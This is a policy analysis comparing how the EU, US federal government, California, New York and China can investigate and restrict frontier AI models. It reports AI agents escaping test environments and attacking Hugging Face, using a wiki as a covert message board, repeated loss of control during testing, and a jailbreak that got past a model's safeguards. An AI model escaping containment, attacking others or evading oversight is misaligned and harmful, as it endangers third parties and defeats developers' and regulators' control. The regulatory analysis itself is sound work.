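The AI Office can ask its questions without settling this dispute. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell models in the EU, so they are providers and must give the office the information it needs to assess their compliance. Information about an escape could show whether the safety procedures for their released models work. The dispute would matter more if the Commission wanted to impose a fine, because it would have to prove that the Act applied to the conduct in question.

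Virkkunen told dpa that a company that considers its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market. But if the company follows that advice and uses the model only internally, the Commission's powers over it are weakest. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, points out another limit. A provider can tell the regulator that it has shut down the model and now uses a different one. He suggests checking whether companies keep their commitments under the Code, and possibly restricting a model's internet access until the provider has solved the safety problem.

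### The Digital Services Act's powers

The Digital Services Act (DSA) applies its strictest rules to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These companies must assess the systemic risks of their services every year, for example to children or elections, and reduce them. They must also pay for an independent annual audit. The Commission supervises them directly, as it does the providers of AI models, but its powers differ in several ways:

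| Power | Digital Services Act | AI Act, for general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| Inspecting premises | Yes | No |
| Technical access | Databases and algorithms, with explanations from the company | APIs, source code, weights and internal tools |
| Interim measures | In the law itself, once proceedings are open | In the implementing regulation, only before proceedings open |
| Binding commitments | For any suspected breach | Only for systemic risks |
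| Maximum fine for a breach | 6% of worldwide annual turnover | 3%, or €15 million if higher |
| Maximum fine for wrong or missing information | 1% | The same as for any other breach |
| Daily penalties for delay | Up to 5% of average daily turnover | No rules on when or how much |

For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine under the DSA is €1.2 billion, twice the maximum under the AI Act. The difference in daily penalties may matter more. Such a company has an average daily turnover of about €55 million, so the Commission could charge it up to €2.7 million for each day it failed to comply with a DSA decision.

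The AI Act is stronger than the DSA in two respects. A company that gives misleading information risks a fine of up to 3% of its turnover, three times the DSA's limit. The Commission can also ask a provider directly to take a model off the market. Under the DSA, it cannot shut down a platform itself. It can ask the national regulator to seek a temporary restriction from a court, but only if all other measures have failed and the breach causes serious harm and involves a crime that threatens people's life or safety.

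### X: 718 days from opening to fine

The Commission opened proceedings against X, formerly Twitter, on 18 December 2023. It sent preliminary findings on 12 July 2024, after 207 days. They covered three points:

- Anyone could buy a blue checkmark that appeared to verify their identity, which could deceive other users.
- X's public archive of advertisements was hard to search and lacked required information.
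- X made it too difficult for researchers to obtain public data.

On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, the first fine under the DSA. The decision came 718 days after the Commission opened proceedings. The Commission took about seven months to issue preliminary findings, then another 511 days (about 17 months) to hear X's defence and reach a decision.

All three points concerned things people could observe from outside the company. The Commission had also been investigating how X dealt with illegal content and manipulation, which depends partly on how its algorithm chooses posts. In January 2025 it demanded internal documents about that algorithm and access to some of X's technical interfaces. It did not decide this part of the case in December 2025. In January 2026, more than two years after opening the case, it extended the investigation of the algorithm because X planned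 to base it on Grok, the AI model of its sister company xAI.

A case about how OpenAI or Anthropic contains its models would more closely resemble the undecided part. The Commission would have to understand test environments, internal logs and engineers' decisions, all of which the company would know far better than the investigators.

### TikTok Lite: 105 days from opening to commitments

TikTok launched TikTok Lite in France and Spain in April 2024. Its rewards programme gave users points for watching videos, liking posts and inviting friends, and users could exchange the points for vouchers. The Commission worried that this would encourage addictive use, especially among children. Under the DSA, TikTok should have assessed the risks before launching such a feature, but it did not provide an assessment when the Commission asked for one.

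On 22 April 2024 the Commission opened proceedings and announced that it intended to suspend TikTok's rewards programme through interim measures. TikTok suspended it voluntarily two days later. On 5 August 2024, 105 days after opening the proceedings, the Commission made binding TikTok's commitments to withdraw the programme from the EU permanently and not to launch another that would get round the withdrawal.

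The case moved quickly partly because the facts were simple, since the Commission only had to establish whether TikTok had a risk assessment. The programme was also new and available in only two EU countries, so TikTok lost little by giving it up. OpenAI or Anthropic would have far more reason to fight an order to withdraw its main model from the whole EU.

The AI Office could still achieve something similar by demanding less. A provider might readily agree to disconnect certain test environments from the internet and report every escape within five days, since these measures would cost it much less than losing customers. The Commission could make them binding because they reduce a systemic risk.

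### Grok: an AI case under platform law

On 26 January 2026 the Commission opened another case against X, after users used Grok to generate manipulated sexual images of real people. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* also mentions possible child sexual abuse material. The Commission is examining whether X assessed and reduced the risks before adding Grok's features to the platform. When the Commission opened the case, it said it could adopt interim measures if X did not make meaningful changes.

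Under the DSA, the Commission can investigate X because millions of people see the images on a large platform, but it has no such power over xAI's model when people use it elsewhere, for instance through an API. The DSA was still the quickest way to act in January 2026, because the Commission's AI Act powers had not yet taken effect. The EU has since banned AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material, with effect from 2 December 2026.

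After the AI Act powers took effect in August, Help Net Security still reported only that the Commission had opened the case. By then the case had lasted more than six months, longer than the whole TikTok Lite case. If it takes as long as the first case against X, the decision will come in mid-January 2028.

### How long an AI case could take

Suppose the Commission opens proceedings against OpenAI on 15 December 2026. At the speed of the TikTok Lite case, it would have binding commitments by 30 March 2027. At the speed of the first X case, it would send preliminary findings in July 2027 and impose a fine in early December 2028:

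| Stage | At TikTok Lite's speed | At X's speed |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | 15 December 2026 | 15 December 2026 |
| Preliminary findings | Not needed | 10 July 2027 |
| Result | Commitments on 30 March 2027 | Fine on 2 December 2028 |

These dates are only a rough guide, since they are based on two cases under another law. The X case was the first the Commission opened under the DSA, and the Commission may now benefit from that experience. But the dispute over models in testing gives OpenAI and Anthropic a defence that neither X nor TikTok had.

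Leading companies replace their AI models several times a year, so by December 2028 OpenAI would probably have retired the models that attacked Hugging Face. A fine could still deter other companies, but a recall would then achieve nothing. The Commission would therefore do better to build its case around how OpenAI tests and contains its models in general. Those practices are likely to outlast any single model, and commitments to improve them would also cover later models.

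In the TikTok Lite case, the Commission opened proceedings and threatened interim measures on the same day. To get a quick result under the AI Act, it would have to threaten OpenAI or Anthropic with an interim measure before opening proceedings, because it cannot order one once proceedings are open.

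## The United States: voluntary testing and the order against two Anthropic models

In June 2026, the United States government used its export control powers to force Anthropic to take two of the most capable AI models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline. The European Commission gained the power to force models offline seven weeks later. The US government had no AI safety statute to rely on. No federal law lets an American regulator test a general-purpose model without the developer's consent, so the government depends on companies to volunteer their models.

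### The centre that tests models

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation is a small unit of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Anthropic and OpenAI agreed in August 2024 to let the government test their models. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed similar agreements in May 2026. MeriTalk reports that the centre has renegotiated the two older agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities.

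The new agreements allow tests before and after release. Developers may also supply versions with some or all of the safeguards removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). The American centre can only request such a version. The Commission might need a formal access decision to get one, but it can fine a provider that refuses.

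The agreements have limits even when companies cooperate. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that those with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the tests and left out other leading developers.

For a time the centre published results anyway. It had a public record of more than forty evaluations when the White House told it to stop publishing them in June 2026, according to The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026), which relies on a Wall Street Journal report. The Standing objects that officials can now control what the public knows about dangerous technology. But a published ranking of models by hacking ability would also be useful to hackers, which is a reason to withhold some results, though hardly all of them.

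The centre is also short of money and leadership. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and had no permanent head in November, according to the Associated Press report *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026). In 2025 the AI Office issued a tender for outside technical help worth about as much as the centre's annual budget.

Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its own offices. Critics fear that politics will influence the findings. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money.

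The centre also has a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The Commerce Department's *Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that President Trump signed an order on 29 September replacing "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" throughout the executive branch.

Some of the centre's work still reaches the public through its partners. In October, Scale AI published DualChem, a benchmark meant to help agencies judge the risks a model poses in chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

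### The executive order of 2 June 2026

Trump had planned to sign a broader order on 21 May but postponed it because he disliked "certain aspects". He reportedly changed his mind after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). According to Mondaq, an earlier plan would have given the government 90 days to review a model before release, but the signed order allows at most 30.

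The full text appears in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It tells several agencies to set up the following process within 60 days:

1. The government develops a classified benchmark for "advanced cyber capabilities".
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence service, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
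3. A developer can ask whether a model it is still developing will be covered.
4. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government choose these partners together. They get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure, such as power grids.

The order counts the period of up to 30 days back from the release to trusted partners, though news reports often describe it as a review before public release. If a developer gives the government access on 1 March and its partners access on 31 March, and the partners then need a month to repair their systems, the public gets the model at the end of April. The order sets no date for a developer that has no trusted partners.

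The order doesn't specify what happens if the government finds a model dangerous, and it expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval before release. It covers only hacking ability, so a model that helps people make a biological virus is outside the process unless it is also good at hacking. Systemic risk under the AI Act includes both dangers.

The Congressional Research Service says there could be gaps if major developers decline to take part, the government defines covered models too narrowly, or the review is too short. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the NSA director's role in both setting the standard and deciding which models meet it, with no outsider to catch mistakes. It also criticises the lack of public criteria for trusted partners.

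The federation suggests that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, check the assessments. These centres don't depend on AI companies for money, but they depend on the government, so they may be better at correcting technical errors than at resisting political pressure.

Law firms advised developers to take the voluntary process seriously. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) says the process could become the foundation for more substantial oversight. Mondaq warns that participation may be nearly mandatory in practice, because a company that declines risks damage to its reputation and closer attention from national security officials.

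### How the government has carried out the order

The White House met its 1 August deadline for the framework but would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). On 4 August it discussed the framework with more than ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Afterwards it was unclear whether the text was final (高, 2026, *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, on the Chinese business news site Yicai).

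Officials told the companies at the meeting that the tests would not include open-weight models for now. This is an odd exception for pre-release testing, since open-weight models are the hardest to recall once released.

The secrecy also favours large companies, because they can prepare for rules that start-ups haven't seen. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups wants the White House to publish the framework, and that most open-source developers were left out of the preview.

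The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration in September. But the administration declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

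That same month, Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a separate voluntary safety pact. The Associated Press found that his administration had not said how it would check whether they complied.

One release suggests that the system is not fully voluntary in practice. In late June, OpenAI limited the launch of its GPT-5.6 models to a few trusted partners at the government's request, and officials reportedly had to approve some of the partners individually. OpenAI already knew about the order against two Anthropic models. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, said companies cannot realistically refuse once the White House sees a national security risk.

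### How Fable 5 and Mythos 5 went offline

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using them, and Anthropic disabled both models for everyone |
| Late June | Partial access returned |
| 30 June | The department lifted the controls |
| 1 July | The date from which Anthropic planned to restore access |

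The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). A US official confirmed to Bloomberg that the Commerce Department had sent it (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). The ban also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic, Fortune (2026) reports.

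The order didn't bar American citizens from using the two models, but Anthropic said it had to disable them for all customers to be sure of complying. An online service with hundreds of millions of users doesn't normally know their citizenship, and checking it would take far longer than an evening. The order therefore had the effect of a worldwide recall. Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, remained available, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

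Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's 30 June announcement that the department had lifted the controls and that access would start to return the next day. The announcement mentions no conditions and does not state whether Anthropic had changed its safeguards or the government had changed its assessment.

### The probable legal basis

The government did not publish the order or its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) names the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely basis. The Act lets the Commerce Department privately inform a company, in what lawyers call an "is-informed" letter, that it needs a licence for an activity that may involve weapons of mass destruction. The department has often sent such letters to chip companies about particular customers in China.

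The letter to Anthropic was much broader, because it covered every foreigner in the world. It could apply to foreigners inside the United States because American export rules count releasing controlled technology to a foreign national there as an export to that person's country.

The legal basis seems open to challenge on at least two points. First, the reported concern was about software vulnerabilities, not weapons of mass destruction. The department could perhaps have relied on its rules about foreign military and intelligence uses, which would fit a concern about China better. Second, Anthropic's customers never received the models. They sent questions to Anthropic's servers and received answers, and the department has said in past advisory opinions that letting foreigners use software over the internet is not normally an export of it.

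The letter did not violate Trump's executive order, which had disclaimed mandatory licensing ten days earlier. Section 3 states only that nothing in that section authorises a licensing requirement, and section 5 preserves agencies' existing legal powers. A developer can therefore take part in voluntary testing, release its model and still receive an export order the same week. Anthropic describes roughly this sequence, saying that the US government helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch.

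### The government's concern and Anthropic's objections

The government's side of the case is known mainly from press reports. Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, reportedly gave the administration a report about a jailbreak, a way to bypass a model's safeguards. According to RANE (2026), a risk analysis company, the jailbreak gave access to Mythos 5 in a way that threatened national security, and the White House worried that China could use the model.

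Anthropic disputes that the problem was serious. It says the letter contained no specific details and that the government presented its evidence only orally. It understood the jailbreak to concern Fable 5, so the accounts differ even on which model was affected. Its main objections were:

- The technique was narrow and essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws.
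- It revealed a few minor vulnerabilities that people already knew about, and other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too.
- Government and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities.
- No company can currently prevent every jailbreak, so the same standard would stop almost all new models.

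Anthropic had a strong interest in making the problem look small, and outsiders can't check its account without the report. Its comparison with GPT-5.5 would be easy to test if someone published the codebase. If the comparison is right, taking Fable 5 offline did little to protect anyone, because attackers could have used a competitor's model.

The government could reply that a minor result doesn't prove a jailbreak is harmless. A technique that finds simple flaws in one codebase might find serious ones in another, and attackers could have improved it while officials and the company argued. But these possibilities would be reasons to test the technique further, and the government has not said whether it did so.

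### What EU law would have required

If the Commission had wanted to take the same models off the EU market under its new powers, it would have had to follow a fuller procedure:

| | The American order | A restriction or recall under Article 93 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing the model first | The government has disclosed no test | Not expressly required, but needed before requesting a new safeguard |
| Reasons | No specific details in the letter, according to Anthropic | The exact grounds |
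| Hearing | Anthropic mentions none before the order | At least ten working days, or afterwards if the case is urgent |
| Court review | Very limited | The General Court can annul the decision |
| Maximum penalty for ignoring it | For wilful violations, $1 million each and 20 years in prison | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The hearing could have made the largest difference. Unless it relied on the exception for urgent cases, the Commission could not have acted before 26 June, even if it had told Anthropic of its plans on 12 June and allowed only the minimum ten working days. The American controls ended four days after that date.

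Anthropic would also have had better arguments in an EU court. A restriction must be necessary and appropriate, and it is hard to call one necessary if other models have the same abilities. The Commission would have needed reliable evidence that the jailbreak was dangerous, and another company's report might not have been enough unless the Commission also ran its own test.

American companies normally challenge federal agencies under the Administrative Procedure Act, but section 1762 of the Export Control Reform Act exempts export controls from that kind of review. A company can still argue that an order violates the Constitution. *Ralls* (2014) concerned President Obama's order that a Chinese-owned company give up wind farm projects near a naval site in Oregon on national security grounds. A federal appeals court held that the company should have had access to the unclassified evidence and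 a chance to rebut it.

Anthropic could have used the same argument, since the order shut down a service it was already selling. The government could have answered that companies have no constitutional right to export. A normal lawsuit would have taken much longer than the 18 days the controls lasted, so only an emergency ruling could have helped.

### Speed and secrecy

A government has good reasons to act quickly and quietly in some national security cases. If a jailbreak turns a public model into a powerful hacking tool, ten working days of notice give attackers another two weeks to use it. Publishing a description of the jailbreak could help people attack other companies' models. If the government knows from a spy or an intercepted message that a foreign state is using the model, explaining its decision could expose the source.

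The possible harms are also unequal. The government can lift a mistaken order, as it did here after 18 days, but it can't undo a successful attack on a hospital or power grid.

These arguments justify acting first and keeping some evidence from the public. They are weaker reasons to withhold the details from Anthropic, because a company can't repair a safeguard without knowing how someone got past it. The government could brief employees with security clearances, or outside lawyers who promise not to pass on what they learn, much as the Commission does with confidential files.

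Just Security points out that secrecy also keeps other developers from knowing whether their models have the same weakness. It asks the department to explain the threat and what companies must do about it. A public explanation could also help the government counter some observers' suspicion that the administration was singling out Anthropic, which the Department of War had designated a supply chain risk in February. Five Democratic senators questioned the basis for the order in a letter to the White House and asked for clear public rules instead of shifting ad hoc instructions.

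The order also risks making companies less willing to tell the government about jailbreaks they find in their own models. Amazon reportedly told the government about a weakness, and Anthropic then lost its two best products for more than two weeks. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress consider how the order affects companies' willingness to comply.

### Proposals in Congress

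Several bills would give the government more information without letting it block ordinary releases. A draft called the Great American AI Act would make developers publish safety reports before they release frontier models. Auditors licensed by the testing centre would look for safety incidents, and each violation would cost $1 million, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Industry critics say the audits could expose trade secrets.

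The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill from July, combines audits and incident reports with an emergency power. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

The bill also addresses an argument like Anthropic's. Its definition of the relevant risks excludes information that is publicly available in a similar form "from a source other than a foundation model" (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026). Anthropic therefore could not rely on GPT-5.5's ability to find the same vulnerabilities, but it might be able to argue that people already knew about them.

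Senator Mark Warner's Secure A.I. Development Act would make testing compulsory. Developers would have to give the NSA a model's weights at least 21 days before release, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026). The NSA's director could only advise the developer on security threats. King & Spalding describes this arrangement as a mandatory checkpoint without formal licensing.

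A company that ignored the bill would pay at least $100,000 for each day the model remained available, or $36.5 million for a full year. The company in the earlier example, with €5 billion a year from EU customers of one model, earns about that much in three days, so the fine would have to be far above the minimum to influence it.

Warner also has a September 2026 bill with Senator Brian Schatz that would create an AI Safety Board and impose daily penalties. Senate negotiators were meanwhile discussing a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. The draft would also override state AI laws, Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

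One of the main disputes is over state laws. In a letter to the Senate published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), a coalition asks for binding federal standards and mandatory independent audits, but wants states to remain free to go further. OpenAI prefers one national standard. Semafor reports more drastic plans from two members of Congress: Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence and pause AI development, and Representative Ro Khanna called for a new agency, certification of new models and criminal penalties for companies.

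Anthropic supports a power to block unsafe releases if a statute sets out a fair and transparent process. Its proposed bill applies only to risks of at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*, and would effectively make the Commerce Department the only agency able to stop a model. If Anthropic's account of the June jailbreak is right, the risk was far below that threshold.

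Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined broader legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* in November 2026. He wants mandatory risk assessments and testing by outsiders, with evaluators working inside the laboratories, as examiners do in large banks. Under his proposal, the government could also block risky training. This would make clear that it can act before a model is released, whereas the European Commission's powers at that stage are uncertain. Amodei would also make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

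Axios reported in December that David Sacks had called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies shape the rules to keep out competitors. The concern is reasonable, because Anthropic can afford resident evaluators and long assessments more easily than a start-up can. But a law that covered only companies spending billions on training would exempt most start-ups, and the waiting period would mainly slow the leaders, including Anthropic. The administration's own framework is open to the same criticism, since the largest companies have read it and most of their smaller competitors have not.

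The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any bill it hasn't passed by then will lapse, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

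## Other AI laws: California, New York, China, South Korea and the United Kingdom

The United States has no federal AI safety law, so states have written their own. The main ones are in California and New York. Both require developers to publish and report information, but neither lets officials test a model or recall it. China comes closest to requiring prior approval. A South Korean ministry can order a service to stop, and the British government tests models if their developers agree.

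| | Can the authority test a model? | What can it order? | Highest fine in the AI law itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | No | Nothing directly; it has to sue | $1 million per violation |
| New York (from January 2027) | No | No withdrawal or recall | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |
| China | Yes, before launch | Corrections, then suspension of the service | None; fines come from other laws |
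| South Korea | It can inspect the company, but the law doesn't provide for model tests | Corrections or suspension | 30 million won (about $21,000) |
| United Kingdom | Only by agreement | Nothing | None |

### California's SB 53

California's governor signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and later fine-tuning counts toward the total. The full text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws. Most of the duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, who must:

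- publish a safety framework, which explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and comply with it;
- publish a report with each new frontier model, including a summary of their risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators;
- regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using their models internally;
- report critical safety incidents to that office within 15 days, or alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

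A company breaks the law if it doesn't follow its own framework. This makes voluntary promises enforceable, but it also encourages companies to make vague ones, because it is harder to prove that a company broke a promise of "appropriate monitoring" than a promise to review every test run within an hour. In the EU, the Commission can assess whether the monitoring was good enough under Article 55, whatever the company promised.

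California's Office of Emergency Services receives summaries, but SB 53 gives it no right to access the model, its weights or the raw test results. Companies may redact trade secrets from what they publish, but they must keep the full version for five years. Only the attorney general can seek a penalty, and only by suing, so a company can present its full defence in court before it pays a penalty.

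SB 53 also requires smaller developers of frontier models to report incidents and publish a shorter report about each model. But its penalty clause covers only large developers, so the law sets no fine for smaller developers that fail to comply.

### Why SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face attack

California's disclosure and enforcement rules did not cover the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, which cites Politico. The main reason is probably the definition of a critical safety incident. Three of its four categories require actual harm. Two require death or injury, and the third requires harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage.

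The fourth category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, even if no harm results. Deception during an evaluation designed to provoke it doesn't count, but OpenAI's models were taking a hacking test, so that exception might not have applied. The state would still have had to show that the models deceived OpenAI, rather than just finding a hole in its defences.

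In August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to frontier models in training or evaluation. The law already applies to some of this work, since a company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts training, and its framework must cover risks from internal use. But the law does not clearly require companies to report a model's escape if nobody is injured.

OpenAI's proposal would fill only part of that gap. In the definition Constantin quotes from it, a serious incident is conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. That would cover the attack on Hugging Face, but perhaps not the agents' use of an Austrian wiki as a message board.

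### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face and similar incidents. The suit relies on two much older and broader areas of law: the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights that a community shares.

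The complaint alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about its precautions. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) adds that OpenAI allegedly failed to set up the continuous monitoring its Preparedness Framework called for. If the Preparedness Framework is also OpenAI's framework under SB 53, the same failure could cost the company up to $1 million per violation under that law.

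Bonta may have preferred the older laws because they offer more remedies than SB 53, which provides only for a penalty. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state is seeking court orders to end the unlawful practices and the nuisance, the return of improperly obtained money, the surrender of profits, and $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants.

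The size of the penalty depends on what the court counts as a violation. OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the two defendants would together owe at most $400,000. If it counted each of the roughly 17,600 actions in the Hugging Face attack, the maximum would be $88 million. It could also count misleading statements, or the people who relied on them.

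A court order could matter more to OpenAI than the money, because a judge could require the company to isolate its test environments or stop certain experiments. No California official can order either under SB 53.

The state still has to prove its case. OpenAI could argue that the harm was too limited for a public nuisance, since Hugging Face found that the attackers had accessed only five customer datasets. But the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* argues that a future loss of control could endanger almost any product connected to the internet.

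### Getting information through a court

Bonta served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, a formal demand for evidence, on 30 September and sued 47 days later. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered the subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. CyberScoop asked OpenAI for comment, but *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) did not report a response.

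If a company resists a subpoena in California, the attorney general has to ask a court to enforce it, but the European Commission can fine a provider for an incomplete answer without going to court first. OpenAI therefore risked less by giving California a thin answer than it would by giving one to the AI Office.

The lawsuit also lets California demand evidence in a way that SB 53 doesn't. Under the state's rules of civil procedure, a party can demand to inspect, copy, test or sample electronically stored information that the other side holds. Bonta could use this rule to request logs, and perhaps permission to test a model in a copy of the environment it escaped from. OpenAI could object that the request was too broad or would expose trade secrets, and the judge would decide.

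This is a slow substitute for an evaluation power. The attorney general can use it only after a lawsuit has begun, and can ask only for what is relevant to that suit. But a judge who has heard both sides controls access, whereas under the AI Act the Commission sets the terms itself.

### Who may audit AI companies in California

Governor Gavin Newsom signed two more laws on 9 September 2026. SB 813 sets criteria for designating independent organisations to verify AI. AB 1405 requires a state register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, after which only registered auditors may carry out the audits the law covers (Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026)). The organisations designated under SB 813 can assess both AI systems and models, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026).

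SB 53 requires a developer to describe in its framework how it uses third parties and to follow that description, but it doesn't require an outside audit. The two new laws could make third-party assessments more credible without giving state officials access to the models.

OpenAI supported both laws. BSA, the software association that also criticised the EU's rules on access to weights, opposed them because California would create its own auditing standards while national and international ones were still developing.

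### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after the legislature agreed to change it, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. She had objected that the first version imposed broad obligations on large models "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

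The first version of New York's RAISE Act would have prohibited developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A court could have used that rule to keep a model off the market. The amendments replaced the prohibition with duties modelled on California's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* finds that the two states now require identical frameworks and transparency reports and define catastrophic risk the same way.

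New York requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days. It will also have a specialised regulator, a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. According to the law firm Davis Polk, the office will enforce some of the duties of large developers and the attorney general will enforce others.

*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the office can also make rules. It might use them to demand more detailed reports. But an agency's rules must stay within the statute, so a rule letting the office take a copy of a model's weights or block a release would invite the objection that CCIA Europe made to the Commission's interim measures.

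The choice of department may still matter in practice. The Department of Financial Services already supervises banks and insurers, so it has staff who know how to question a company about its risk controls. California's incident reports go to an office that mainly prepares for disasters such as fires and earthquakes.

### China: a filing that works like an approval

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services have applied since 15 August 2023. They cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. Under Article 17, a service that can influence public opinion or mobilise people needs a security assessment, and its provider must file the algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. In practice, these requirements apply to public chatbots.

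The company tests its service first, or hires someone to do it. A technical document that a national standards committee published in February 2024 sets out how, and a national standard on the same subject has applied since November 2025. The 2024 document requires, among other things:

- **Training data.** Reviewers read at least 4,000 randomly chosen items, and at least 96% must be acceptable.
- **Answers.** The company keeps at least 2,000 test questions. Testers check at least 1,000 answers, and at least 90% must be acceptable.
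- **Refusals.** The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should not answer, and no more than 5% of harmless questions on sensitive subjects.

The last limit stops a company from passing the test with a chatbot that refuses to discuss anything political.

The document lists 31 risks, starting with content that violates "core socialist values", such as incitement to overthrow the state. It also lists discrimination, breaches of trade secrets and violations of privacy. The tests therefore mostly concern what a chatbot tells its users. The European Commission's main concerns, such as cyberattacks and loss of control, need different tests, because a model could answer all 2,000 questions properly and still be able to break into a computer network.

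The company submits its results to the regulator's local branch, and officials then test the model themselves. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that officials were asking models from companies including ByteDance and Alibaba large sets of questions, and reviewing training data and safety procedures. An employee of one AI company told the newspaper that the company's model had failed the first time for reasons that weren't very clear, and that passing had taken months.

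The Chinese procedure is formally a filing, but for public chatbots it works as prior approval. Unlike an EU provider that notifies the Commission, a Chinese company normally waits for clearance before it launches. Baidu, for example, opened its chatbot Ernie Bot to the general public on 31 August 2023, after receiving approval.

Whether the process is called a filing or a licence matters legally, because China's Administrative Licensing Law bars ministries from creating new licences through their own rules, and the Interim Measures are ministry rules. A company could therefore argue that the regulator may receive its filing but not withhold permission. Few companies are likely to try this, because they will need the same regulator to clear their next product.

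### Inspections and suspension in China

Article 19 lets the authorities inspect a service after launch. On request, the company must explain the source, size and type of its training data, how the data was labelled, and how the algorithm works. It must also provide the necessary technical and data support. This wording is broad enough to include test access, but it lacks the detail on weights, speed and logging found in the EU's implementing regulation. Inspectors must keep trade secrets confidential.

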